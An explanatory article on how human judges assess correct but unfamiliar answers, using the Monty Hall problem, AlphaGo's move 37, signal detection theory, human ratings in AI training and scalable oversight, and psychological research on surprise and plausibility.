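# How human judges evaluate correct but unfamiliar answers they cannot easily verify

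## Two kinds of error in judging an answer

A person judging an answer can reject one that is correct (a false rejection) or accept one that is wrong (a false acceptance). When an answer is hard to check, the judge has to rely on plausibility, which is how believable the answer seems before anyone has checked it. Plausibility is a poor guide when the answer is unfamiliar, meaning that the judge did not expect it and cannot readily connect it with what they know. This is an old problem in psychology and mathematics teaching. It has become a practical problem in artificial intelligence because developers use human ratings to train and supervise AI systems, which sometimes give answers that are right for reasons the rater cannot follow.

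### The Monty Hall problem

In September 1990 Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist at the American magazine *Parade*, answered a reader's question about a game show puzzle, known as the Monty Hall problem after the host of *Let's Make a Deal*. One of three doors hides a car, and the other two hide goats. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door, say door 3, to reveal a goat, and then offers the contestant the chance to switch to door 2. Vos Savant advised switching, because door 1 wins with probability 1/3 and door 2 with 2/3.

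*Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991) reports Marilyn vos Savant's estimate that she received 10,000 letters about her answer to the Monty Hall problem. The great majority disagreed with her, and close to 1,000 of the critics signed as PhDs. *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host* (Weiner) quotes her tally that 92% of the letters from the general public and 65% of those from universities opposed her answer. Robert Sachs, a professor of mathematics, told her that once the host has ruled out one door, each of the other two has probability 1/2, and he asked her to confess her error.

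Letters probably overstate how common the error is, since readers who agree with a columnist have little reason to write, but experiments also find it is common. The systematic review *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) cites cross-cultural research in which 79% to 87% of people stayed with their first door. Staying does not by itself prove a false belief, because someone who thinks the odds are equal sees no loss in staying. But the review also finds that most people do think the odds are equal.

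Checking the answer takes about a minute. Suppose the contestant has picked door 1 and the car is equally likely to be behind any of the three.

| Car is behind | Host opens | Result of staying | Result of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 or door 3 | Win | Lose |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | Lose | Win |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | Lose | Win |

Switching wins in two cases out of three. The second column also shows where Sachs went wrong. If the car is behind door 1, the host can open either of the others, and if he picks at random, he opens door 3 half the time. The chance that the car is behind door 1 and he opens door 3 is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3, so the chance that the car is there and he opens door 3 is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. Once he has opened door 3, the car is twice as likely to be behind door 2 as behind door 1.

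Playing the game is a weaker check than listing the cases. Hall ran it for Tierney at his dining table, and Tierney won four of ten games by staying and eight of ten by switching. If switching won only half the time, a player would still win eight or more games in ten about once in 18 attempts, so a sceptic could reasonably have asked for more rounds. Tens of thousands of students had already played similar games at vos Savant's suggestion, with the same result. Sachs conceded, and Tierney writes that many of vos Savant's other academic critics eventually did too, though most didn't send her a retraction.

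Vos Savant's answer depends on an assumption that the printed puzzle left out, that the host must always open a door with a goat and offer the switch. Hall noticed this gap and exploited it when he played the game with Tierney. When Tierney started with a wrong door, Hall opened it, and when he started with the right one, Hall let him switch away from the car. A reader who rejected the answer on these grounds had a fair complaint, and Weiner says he wrote to vos Savant to make it. Vos Savant told Tierney, however, that her professorial critics had never got past their first impression. Sachs's letter supports her claim, because he accepted the set-up and got the probability wrong.

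### Move 37

The second case comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game baffled the expert commentators. Hassabis (2026), who led DeepMind then and still does, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that they at first thought it was a mistake. According to a contributor to the online discussion *what was so great about move 37*, Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, put the stone on his demonstration board during the broadcast and then moved it elsewhere because he assumed somebody had entered the move wrongly. Google DeepMind puts the chance of the move at 1 in 10,000.

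Redmond had no equivalent of the three-row table. The main developer of KataGo, a later Go program, explains why in the same discussion. The difficulty with move 37 is judging whether the positions it leads to will be good over the next 50 to 100 moves, and strong players judge this by a trained intuition that they mostly cannot put into words. The sequences that follow the move are not especially complicated and pose no tactical problem. The developer doubts that anyone could give a useful verbal explanation of the move.

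Hassabis calls the move decisive and writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. That alone is weak evidence, since a stronger player can win despite a bad move. Analysis by later programs is better evidence. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (AI Sensei, 2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. KataGo's developer agrees that the move was good but adds that it barely changed the evaluation of the game and that AlphaGo had other options of about equal value. The move was therefore "correct" in a looser sense than the answer to the Monty Hall problem is. It was among the best moves available, and the commentators who thought it was a blunder were wrong.

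### Four properties of an answer

The two cases separate things that are easy to run together. An answer can be correct or not. It can be familiar to the judge or not. The judge may or may not be able to explain it, and the mental work this takes, given what they know, is its explanatory difficulty. Finally, it has a verification cost: the time, skill and resources that a given judge needs to check it to a stated standard. (A legible solution, one that lets its reader see whether it is correct, brings that cost down.)

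| Answer | Correct? | Familiar? | Can the judge explain it? | Cheap to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching wins with probability 2/3 | Yes | No | With effort | Yes |
| Switching makes no difference | No | Yes | Yes, but the explanation is false | Yes |
| Move 37 | Yes, in the looser sense | No | No | Not in 2016 |

The middle row deserves as much attention as the other two. Sachs had a short, clear explanation, but it was wrong. He made both kinds of error in the same letter, since he falsely rejected 2/3 and falsely accepted 1/2. Conversely, Saenen and colleagues point out that people may know the correct odds, 1/3 and 2/3, without understanding why they are correct.

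Correctness depends only on the answer, while the other three properties also depend on who is judging and when. Move 37 looked like a slip to Redmond, but a recent version of KataGo's neural network gives it a weight of about 25% among the possible moves before searching ahead, which makes it an ordinary candidate for the program. The move is also easier to check now, because anyone can download KataGo and have it evaluate the position. This check provides only a strong program's opinion, without reasons, so the move remains hard to explain.

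### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

When a judge has to call an answer right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | Hit | False rejection |
| Answer is wrong | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

We learn little about how good a judge is by counting only one kind of error, since someone who accepts every answer never makes a false rejection. Psychologists deal with this using signal detection theory, which separates a judge's discrimination from their acceptance threshold. In this theory, each answer seems to the judge to have some amount of support. Correct answers seem better supported on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination is how far apart the groups are, and the acceptance threshold is the level of apparent support above which the judge accepts an answer.

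Two rates are enough to estimate both. The hit rate H is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation up, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and higher values mean better discrimination. The value of c is zero when the line falls midway between the two groups, positive for a strict judge, and negative for a lenient one. The formulas assume, as a convenient approximation, that support follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups.

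Take an invented judge who sees familiar and unfamiliar answers, some correct and some wrong in each group.

| Answers | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.282 | −0.524 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.253 | −1.555 | 1.81 | 0.65 |

Out of 100 correct answers of each kind, the judge wrongly rejects 10 familiar ones and 40 unfamiliar ones. Out of 100 wrong answers of each kind, the judge accepts 30 familiar ones and only 6 unfamiliar ones. d′ is the same in both rows, so the judge separates right from wrong equally well in both groups but demands more of the unfamiliar answers before accepting them. If an experiment had recorded only the rejections of correct answers, we couldn't tell whether the judge was worse at judging unfamiliar answers or stricter with them.

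Whether the extra strictness is a fault depends on how often unfamiliar answers are right. If both errors are equally bad, and p is the share of correct answers in what the judge sees, the threshold that gives the fewest errors is c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′. The judge's threshold for familiar answers, −0.38, is best when about 66% of them are correct, and the threshold for unfamiliar answers, 0.65, is best when about 24% are. The judge therefore behaves as if only about a quarter of unfamiliar answers were correct, which may be about right, or even too high, for unsolicited proofs from strangers. But if the unfamiliar answers come from a source that is right nine times in ten, the judge would reject about 45 of every 100, and 36 of those would be correct.

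The measure c locates the line relative to the two groups of answers, so a shift in both groups can have the same effect on c as a shift in the line. A judge would produce the same H and F with a fixed standard if every unfamiliar answer, right or wrong, seemed about one standard deviation less believable. Distinguishing a shift in the line from a shift in the groups takes evidence about why unfamiliar answers seem less believable.

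### Human ratings in the training of AI

AI developers depend on judgements of this sort. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes the basic method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers ask people many questions about which outputs are better or worse, and use the replies to train a reward model that predicts human ratings. They then optimise the AI system to score well on the reward model, which stands in for the human raters during training. People contribute more than ratings. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgement at every stage of the training meant to make systems behave as people prefer, from selecting data to auditing finished systems and overseeing them in use.

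A reward model that predicts ratings accurately will also predict the raters' mistakes. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many ratings, but mistakes do not cancel if most raters err in the same direction, as vos Savant's correspondents did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this "systematic human error" in *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda. In AISI's setup, a model produces text, code or actions whose quality someone could in theory establish, even if it is not immediately apparent. Human raters, perhaps with the help of weaker AI systems, express preferences about these outputs, and developers use the preferences to train the model. AISI assumes that the model has more knowledge of the task than the raters do, and asks how training can still lead to good outputs. Its example is a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will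 run.

A rater who knows more than the model can catch its mistakes and recognise its good answers, but both abilities weaken as the model overtakes the rater. Irving and Askell expected advanced systems to give plausible answers that are wrong in ways that are not obvious. They add that this can happen without any intention to deceive, since a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people say are best. Raters can also make the opposite error, marking down a correct answer because it is unfamiliar, and training then steers the system away from it. For research tasks that are hard to supervise and have no clear test of success, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says that human approval "does not indicate correctness". That is probably too strong for most rating work today, where raters can still check a good deal. But models are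 outperforming people on a growing range of tasks, and *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026) already lists competition mathematics and coding among them.

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge reliably on their own. AISI describes the idea as reducing a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make well. For example, a rater might use an AI assistant, or might pick the winner of a debate between two strong models over an answer.

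Such methods are hard to test, because only someone who knows which answers were right can calculate H and F. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) get around this with a design called sandwiching, taken from an earlier proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. They choose tasks on which a model is already more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end. This puts the non-experts in the position everyone would be in with a more capable system, except that someone can tell them afterwards how they did. The design can't be used on tasks where the model is more capable than the experts too, because nobody could mark the results.

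## Surprise and the difficulty of explaining

Move 37 at first surprised Redmond, and vos Savant's answer presumably surprised most of her readers. Psychologists disagree about whether surprise measures how far an event departs from what a person expected or how hard the event is to explain. The disagreement affects how far judges should trust their own surprise, since a correct answer can be hard to explain simply because the judge lacks the relevant knowledge.

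### Surprise as a failed expectation

The expectation account is the older and more intuitive of the two. People hold organised beliefs about how things usually go, which psychologists call schemas. Reisenzein, Meyer and Niepel (2012), in *Surprise*, describe an evolved mechanism that detects discrepancies between schemas and new information and then starts the process of adapting to them. Larger discrepancies produce stronger surprise. Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl (2019), in *The cognitive-evolutionary model of surprise*, reviewed the evidence and found support for most of the model's assumptions, although two of the three reviewers had helped devise the model.

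The best evidence for the account comes from people's reactions to answers. In a study by Reisenzein, people took a multiple-choice quiz, said how confident they were in each choice, and then saw the correct answer. Their surprise was closely related to their earlier confidence. Moore and Schatz (2020), in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, asked 446 people to guess the weights of five strangers from photographs and to say how likely each guess was to be within ten pounds. They then learned the true weight and rated their surprise from 0 to 100. Each extra point of confidence went with 0.61 points more surprise when the guess was wrong and 0.63 points less when it was right. In a later study, the pattern held for a simple confidence rating but not when Moore and Schatz measured confidence by the width of the range people gave. A stranger's weight hardly needs explaining, so the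 participants were probably reacting to a failed expectation.

How much an outcome surprises people depends on more than how probable they thought it was. The psychologists Teigen and Keren told people about Erik, a runner in a 5,000-metre race with two laps to go. Some read that all the runners were bunched together, and others that Erik was second, behind a clear leader and far ahead of the rest. The second group gave Erik a better chance of winning (37% against 14%) but said they would be slightly more surprised if he won (4.16 against 3.96 on a five-point scale). Teigen and Keren concluded that surprise depends on the contrast between what happened and the most likely alternative. When the runners are bunched together, no other runner is especially likely to win, so a win for Erik is less surprising.

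### Surprise as difficulty of explaining

The main argument for the explanation account comes from cases like a rock coming through the window, which surprises even someone who had no expectations about rocks. In everyday life, far too many things could happen next for anyone to have assigned each a probability, and Kahneman and Miller argued in 1986 that people often make sense of events only afterwards. A defender of the expectation account can reply that people have a standing belief that windows stay whole, but this does not so easily explain why surprise fades once people find an explanation. For example, someone who expects their house keys to be in their pocket and finds them missing stops being surprised on remembering that they left them in the door, even though their expectation was still wrong.

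Foster and Keane set out and tested the most developed version of this account, the metacognitive explanation-based theory, in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others* (2015). "Metacognitive" refers to people's sense of their own thinking. According to the theory, the situation and the surprising outcome bring knowledge to mind, which the person uses to link the two. The person also roughly tracks how much remembering and inference this takes, and experiences that amount of work as surprise.

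Suppose you are walking home and find that your wallet is missing from your pocket. You are surprised, but you can quickly think of explanations, such as that you dropped it, left it in a shop, or had it stolen. Now suppose that your belt is missing from your jeans. Foster and Keane could think of only one explanation, that you had left it at airport security. They therefore expected people to find the missing belt much more surprising than the missing wallet, and expected that mentioning an airport would remove much of the difference.

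The two accounts may describe different moments. In *Surprise, defence, or making sense*, Pezzo (2003) proposed a two-stage model while studying hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one knew all along how something would turn out. An unexpected outcome produces initial surprise, which prompts an attempt to make sense of it. If the attempt succeeds, the surprise fades and the outcome comes to seem obvious. If it fails, the person is left with what Pezzo calls resultant surprise, and hindsight bias shrinks or even reverses. His four experiments supported the model, although, as Foster and Keane point out, he did not directly measure whether people had made sense of the outcome. One advantage of the model is that it allows people to be surprised before they try to explain anything, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that surprise reflects explanatory work already done.

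### Surprise and probability ratings compared

If surprise is only a response to improbability, equally improbable outcomes should be equally surprising. *Making Sense of Surprise* (Maguire, Maguire and Keane, 2011) tested this by collecting ratings of probability and surprise for the same outcomes. In the first experiment, 84 students read four descriptions of the weather. For each, they rated the chance of rain the next day and how surprised they would be, from 1 to 7, if it rained.

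| Description of the weather | Rated chance of rain | Surprise if it rained |
|---|---|---|
| It rains five days a week | 77% | 1.5 |
| A cold front will bring unsettled weather | 79% | 1.6 |
| It rains one day a week | 15% | 2.6 |
| High pressure will bring clear, sunny weather | 16% | 5.2 |

In the last two rows, students thought rain about equally unlikely but would have been far more surprised by it after the sunny forecast. According to Maguire and colleagues, this is because "one day a week" allows for a wet day, so rain tomorrow needs no special explanation, whereas rain under high pressure does.

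There are two reasons for caution. The researchers excluded 23 of the 84 students for putting the chance of rain above 20% in the "one day a week" case, and this exclusion alone guarantees a low average in that row, though the remaining 61 still showed the difference. Maguire and colleagues also acknowledge that the contrast account could explain the result, since only the sunny forecast creates a definite expectation for rain to contradict.

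The other three experiments used short stories, such as one about Anna, who sets her alarm for 7 a.m. before a job interview. Across stories of this kind, 52 students rated their surprise at 4.95 on average when they read only the outcome (the alarm failed to ring) and at 4.46 when they also read a cause (there had been a power cut). Adding an irrelevant detail (Anna slept well) made no difference. A power cut together with a failed alarm cannot be more probable than a failed alarm alone, so surprise seems to have fallen along with probability.

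But this is true only of probability calculated mathematically. In the fourth experiment, 40 students rated surprise and 60 others rated probability. Adding an explanation lowered surprise from 5.07 to 4.21 and raised the rated probability from 15% to 24%. Across the 32 outcomes, surprise and rated probability had a correlation of −0.52, so one accounts for about 27% of the variation in the other. Teigen and Keren's contrast, the gap between the probability of the most likely outcome and that of the actual one, was more weakly correlated with surprise, at 0.30. That correlation was not statistically significant, but with just 32 outcomes, this doesn't rule out the contrast account. The weather experiment is therefore the only one of the four in which surprise clearly diverged from the probabilities people reported.

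### Foster and Keane's eight experiments

Foster and Keane ran eight experiments with students at University College Dublin. Nearly all the experiments compared "known" surprises, such as a missing wallet, with "less-known" ones, such as a missing belt. In one pair, a woman finds after swimming that her skin has turned either red or turquoise. Surprise ratings again ran from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Students | What varied besides known or less-known | Known | Less-known | Effect of the other factor |
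|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Nothing | 3.74 | 5.19 | – |
| 2 | 40 | Partial explanation in the story | 2.81 | 4.50 | 2.90 with it, 4.41 without |
| 3 | 40 | Task before rating | 3.92 | 5.73 | 4.40 after explaining, 5.27 after comprehension questions |
| 4 | 60 | Task before rating; hint that the situation was usual or unusual | 4.51 | 6.21 | 5.09 after explaining, 5.56 after questions; no effect of the hint |
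| 5 | 40 | Number of explanations requested | 3.46 | 5.74 | Known: 3.17 for one, 3.75 for three. Less-known: 5.72 and 5.76 |
| 6a | 32 | Helpful or misleading keyword | Counted explanations | Counted explanations | 1.73 explanations with a helpful word, 1.48 with a misleading one |
| 6b | 32 | Helpful or misleading keyword | 3.84 | 6.05 | 4.52 with a helpful word, 5.37 with a misleading one |
| 6c | 32 | Helpful or misleading keyword | Rated probability | Rated probability | No reliable effect |

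The difference between known and less-known surprises is large every time. In experiments 2 to 6b it accounts for between 63% and 90% of the variation in surprise ratings that the other factors leave over. It rests on fewer stories than the table suggests, though. Experiments 1 and 2 used stories from Maguire and colleagues' earlier work, and experiments 3 to 6 all drew on a single set of nine. (Experiments 3 and 4 also appear in Foster and Keane (2013), in *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do*, which is an earlier report of the same data and not a replication.)

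The partial explanations in experiment 2 were sentences such as "Her handbag was open" in a story about a lost wallet. They lowered surprise by about a point and a half and narrowed the range of explanations people gave afterwards. For example, 35% of people who didn't read the sentence about the handbag suggested that the woman had dropped the wallet before it got into her handbag, while nobody who read the sentence suggested this.

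Foster and Keane's Experiments 3 and 4 are harder to interpret. Students who wrote an explanation before giving their rating were less surprised than students who had answered two simple questions about the story. Maguire and colleagues had tried something similar with 95 students and found no such effect. Those who wrote their own explanation were about as surprised (4.84) as those who simply rated the outcome (5.01), and only those who read an explanation as part of the story were less surprised (3.97). The results may conflict because Foster and Keane's comparison group had to answer a question about the strange outcome. The question may have made the outcome more striking, in which case explaining did not lower surprise at all. Maguire and colleagues interpret their result to mean that speculating leaves people unsure of the cause, and that surprise falls only when people become less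 uncertain.

Asking for more explanations had the opposite effect to asking for one. In experiment 5, students who had to give three explanations for a known surprise found it more surprising than those who had to give one. Ratings for the less-known surprises did not change, perhaps because they were already near the top of the scale.

In the last three experiments, students saw a single word between the situation and the outcome. In one scenario, Gary is sitting in a café on holiday in France. In one version, his next-door neighbour walks past, and the word "copycat" helps to explain why, while "circus" does not. In the other version, a rhino charges through the café, and "circus" is the word that helps. Misleading words raised surprise by 1.27 points for known outcomes and by 0.45 for less-known ones.

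### Low probability under another name?

Missing belts are harder to explain than missing wallets, but they are also rarer, and the same is true of turquoise skin and rhinos in cafés. Foster and Keane chose their less-known outcomes by asking a separate group to sort outcomes by whether they fell within the range of reasonable ones, which is close to asking how probable they were. So we can't tell from the biggest effect in the experiments which account is right.

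Foster and Keane saw this problem, and ran experiment 6c to deal with it. They reasoned that if the keywords changed surprise without changing rated probability, then surprise could not simply be low probability. They found no reliable effect of the keywords on probability and concluded that the two ratings behave differently. The averages for each condition make this less convincing. (The last column averages the figures that Foster and Keane give for four sets of stories.)

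| Outcome and keyword | Explanations written (6a) | Surprise (6b) | Rated probability (6c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, helpful | 1.92 | 3.20 | 40% |
| Known, misleading | 1.55 | 4.47 | 34% |
| Less-known, helpful | 1.55 | 5.83 | 11% |
| Less-known, misleading | 1.41 | 6.28 | 8% |

As surprise rises, rated probability falls at every step. The keywords' effect on probability is small and could be chance, but with 32 students the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The number of explanations predicts surprise no better than probability does, since it is the same in the two middle rows while surprise differs by more than a point. Foster and Keane also tested for a correlation between probability and surprise within each of the four conditions and found it in only one. But each test used eight stories, so a correlation weaker than about 0.71 would not have reached significance.

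Experiment 5 is better evidence for Foster and Keane's theory. If explanations matter only because they make an event seem more probable, then thinking of three explanations should reduce surprise at least as much as thinking of one. Instead surprise went up, as we would expect if people respond to how hard the task felt. The probability account could still explain this result, because people who struggle to find a third explanation may conclude that the event was unlikely after all. Foster and Keane did not collect probability ratings in that experiment, so we can't check.

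Response times should also reflect the difficulty of explaining, because harder explanations ought to take longer. Students were about a second slower to rate less-known stories in experiment 2 (6.4 seconds versus 5.4), but the difference was not reliable in experiments 4 or 6b. Foster and Keane consider response time a crude measure.

Probability and difficulty of explaining may not be as separate as the question assumes. Maguire and colleagues suggest that people often judge how likely an event is by asking themselves how surprised they would be if it happened. If so, people would rate a hard-to-explain event as both less likely and more surprising, and the two ratings would move together even if the explanation account were right. This is a reasonable reading of the results, but it makes the theory hard to test with ratings of everyday events. The evidence does show that surprise depends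 on what comes to the person's mind, because a single word or sentence can change how surprising the same outcome is.

### A claim in a network of beliefs

ECHO, a computer model by the philosopher Paul Thagard, shows how a person's other beliefs can count against a claim. Each proposition has a score between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). A positive link joins propositions that support each other, usually because one helps to explain the other, and a negative link joins propositions that conflict. Observations and memories get some extra support. The program starts with scores near zero and adjusts them in rounds until they stop changing.

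Suppose a friend tells a man that his belt is missing, and he has not yet looked. He remembers putting it on that morning, which gives him reason to believe it is still on and to doubt his friend. Taking it off at airport security would explain how it could be missing, and if he flew that day, his memory of the flight supports that explanation.

In each round, a score fades by a fixed fraction and is then pushed towards 1 or −1 by the scores of its neighbours. If every link is as strong as the fading, which keeps the sums simple, each score settles at

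a = n / (1 + |n|)

Here n is the total score of the positively linked neighbours minus the total score of the negatively linked ones, plus 1 if the proposition is an observation or a memory.

| Proposition | He has not flown | He flew today |
|---|---|---|
| I put my belt on this morning (memory) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| My belt is still on | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| My belt is missing (the claim) | −0.45 | 0.00 |
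| I took it off at airport security | −0.31 | 0.37 |
| I flew today (memory) | Not in the network | 0.58 |

For the claim in the middle column, n = −0.31 − 0.51 = −0.82, and −0.82/1.82 = −0.45. The man rejects the claim although nothing he remembers rules it out. In the last column he is undecided, because the explanation now supports the claim as strongly as his belief that the belt is still on opposes it.

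Foster and Keane think a model of this kind could show how people choose between competing explanations, but they criticize it for leaving out where the propositions and links come from. A man who flew that morning but does not think of the security check has the network in the middle column, even though he knows everything he needs for the other network. Many of vos Savant's readers were probably in this position. They knew that the host would never open the door with the car behind it, but they did not connect this with the odds.

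### Surprise at patterns

Some surprises involve outcomes that are all equally probable. In 2009 the Bulgarian national lottery drew the same six numbers twice in a row. Any other set of numbers would have been just as unlikely the second time, but this repeat led to an official inquiry. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, propose that people are surprised when they notice a pattern where they thought there was only chance. They measure the surprise of an observation x as

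d(x) = log₂(1/P(x)) − C(x)

P(x) is the probability of x if the person's current beliefs are right, and the first term is the number of bits needed to record x on that assumption. C(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that would print x. Any particular series of 30 coin flips has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, so the first term is always 30. A jumbled series has no description much shorter than itself, so d is about 0. Thirty tails in a row has a short description, whose length the paper gives as 18 for illustration, so d is 30 − 18 = 12.

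This is the clearest case of surprise without any difference in probability. Maguire, Moser and colleagues regard it as consistent with Foster and Keane's theory, because finding a short description of data is in a sense explaining it. The fit seems looser than that, because thirty tails in a row is very surprising on this formula, yet an explanation comes to mind immediately (the coin has two tails), which should keep surprise low on Foster and Keane's theory. Pezzo's two stages may help here, if the pattern causes the initial surprise and the explanation then removes it.

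In the paper's experiment, 130 students tried to pick out a real, randomly generated lottery ticket from among five sequences. About 65% succeeded, where guessing would give 20%, but the researchers had chosen the other four sequences to be more patterned than the ticket. The experiment tests the formula only indirectly, because the students ranked how likely each sequence was to be the real ticket, not how surprising it was. The model is also of limited use for an answer like vos Savant's, because people's surprise at 2/3 did not come from seeing a pattern in it.

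### From everyday stories to technical answers

Foster and Keane's participants were told to treat the events they read about as having happened, and only had to say how surprising the events were. A person judging an answer, by contrast, does not know whether it is true. The experiments also accepted any cause that came to mind as an explanation, and nobody checked whether it was the right one. But an explanation of a mathematical answer can be quick, satisfying and false, as Sachs's was.

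Judges also vary in how much they know about a technical subject. Foster and Keane expect people who know more to be less surprised, because they have more to build explanations from. That is plausible for lost wallets, which everyone knows something about. But an explanation can also create surprise, as in an example they describe from the philosopher Jonathan Adler. Two friends are watching American football when a player punts on third down, which is earlier than usual. The friend who knows little about the game is surprised only after the other explains why the punt is odd. Likewise, a beginner at Go might have watched move 37 without surprise, while Redmond assumed that it was a mistake in the record. For technical answers, then, surprise probably rises with knowledge before it falls, and a judge who isn't surprised may simply know too little to notice anything strange.

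The quiz and weight-guessing studies are closer to judging answers, and in them surprise varied with confidence, as the expectation account predicts. Neither varied how hard the answers were to explain. Moore and Schatz also found that surprise at one answer did not make people less confident about the next. A direct test of the explanation account would use correct technical answers that judges rate as equally improbable and vary how easily the judges can explain them. It would also have to include wrong answers and record which answers the judges accept, because surprise ratings alone give neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate.

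## Why what is hard to explain seems implausible

Trouble explaining an answer may not only surprise a judge but also push them towards deciding that the answer is false. Munnich and Ranney (2019), in *Learning From Surprise*, write that people tend to find an outcome less plausible when it is very difficult to explain. The inference has four steps:

1. The judge finds the claim hard to explain.
2. The judge notices the difficulty.
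3. The judge blames the claim for the difficulty, and not their own ignorance.
4. The judge lowers their estimate of the probability that the claim is true.

Imagine a reader of vos Savant's column who cannot see why switching should win two times in three. She tries for a minute, gets nowhere, and knows that she is getting nowhere. She might conclude that she is weak at probability. If she concludes instead that there is nothing to see, she will think the answer less likely to be true. (Many of the letter writers also had a rival answer, 1/2, so trouble explaining 2/3 was probably only part of why they rejected it.)

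*The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* (Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2023) treats a plausibility judgement as a judgement of whether it makes sense that an event could have happened as it did. One theory it reviews uses the example of a bottle that rolls off a shelf. If the bottle smashes, people can easily connect this with what they know about bottles. If it melts, they have to invent an explanation, such as a metal room heated like an oven. If plausibility is simply this kind of fit, a claim that is hard to explain is implausible by definition, and no inference is involved. But people can believe things that they cannot explain, as Saenen and colleagues point out about the Monty Hall odds, so the question remains of when difficulty leads to disbelief.

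### Explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

The evidence is strongest for the reverse effect, in which explaining something makes it more believable. Koehler's 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, collected experiments in which people became more confident in a hypothesis after explaining it or imagining that it was true. In one, by Carroll, people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election thought his victory more likely than people who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Koehler argued that people must temporarily assume a hypothesis is true to explain it, and that this affects how they interpret the evidence and what further evidence they look for.

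A false claim can be very believable when it has a ready explanation. Munnich and Ranney describe an online study in which 79% of American participants believed that the rate of traffic deaths had risen between 2005 and 2010. The most common reasons they gave were drunk driving, mobile phones and texting at the wheel. The rate had in fact fallen by 27%, from 145 deaths per million residents to 106.

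Explaining a claim makes people believe it more, but this does not show that failing to explain it makes them believe it less. A 1985 experiment by Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues comes closer to showing the second effect. The researchers asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches, came to think they were more likely to catch it. Students who tried to imagine harder symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, came to think they were less likely to catch it.

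Munnich and Ranney also cite Hirt and Markman's *Multiple Explanation* (1995) for the link between difficulty and implausibility. Hirt and Markman asked people to explain either one or two possible outcomes of an event. Explaining a second outcome reduced the first outcome's influence on people's judgments, but only when they found the second plausible. This is indirect evidence at best, because it shows that plausibility changes the effect of explaining, while the claim is that difficulty in explaining something makes it seem implausible.

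Ease and plausibility can also move in opposite directions. In *Coming to Grips With the Past*, De Brigard and colleagues had people imagine other ways events in their own lives could have gone. When people imagined an alternative four times instead of once, they found it easier to imagine but less plausible. Perhaps going over the alternative also reminded them why it had not happened.

### The British–Gurkha war experiments

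The experiments psychologists most often cite as evidence for the full inference used a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The account gives each side some advantages. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were fighting in mountains they knew, against commanders used to war on the plains.

In Sanna, Schwarz and Small's *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* (2002), participants read an account of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and learned who had won. In Munnich and Ranney's retelling of the first experiment, a control group thought a British victory slightly more likely than a Gurkha one. Other groups listed either two or ten thoughts about why one of the sides might have won. People who listed two gave the side they wrote about a better chance than the control group did, but people who listed ten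 found the task harder and gave their side a worse chance. If people only counted reasons, ten should have persuaded them more than two. Sanna, Schwarz and Small concluded that people also used the feeling of difficulty, as though reasons that are hard to find must be scarce.

The second experiment tried to create the feeling of difficulty without changing the number of reasons. Some participants furrowed their brows, as people do when they concentrate, while considering one outcome of the war. They found the task harder than the other participants did and thought the outcome less likely. A frown provides no information about the war, so if the result is sound, the feeling alone was enough to lower their estimates.

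A companion paper about the same war shows the size of the effect. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, ran two experiments with 56 and 79 students. Apart from a control group, who did not learn the outcome, students read that one side had won. Some then listed thoughts about how the other side could have won. The table gives the average probability of victory for the side that lost. (In the second experiment students rated the winning side, so those figures are 100% minus their ratings.)

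| What students did | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Did not learn the outcome, listed nothing | 55% | 52% |
| Learned the outcome, listed nothing | – | 42% |
| Learned the outcome, listed two thoughts | 45% | 46% |
| Learned the outcome, listed ten thoughts | 24% | 32% |

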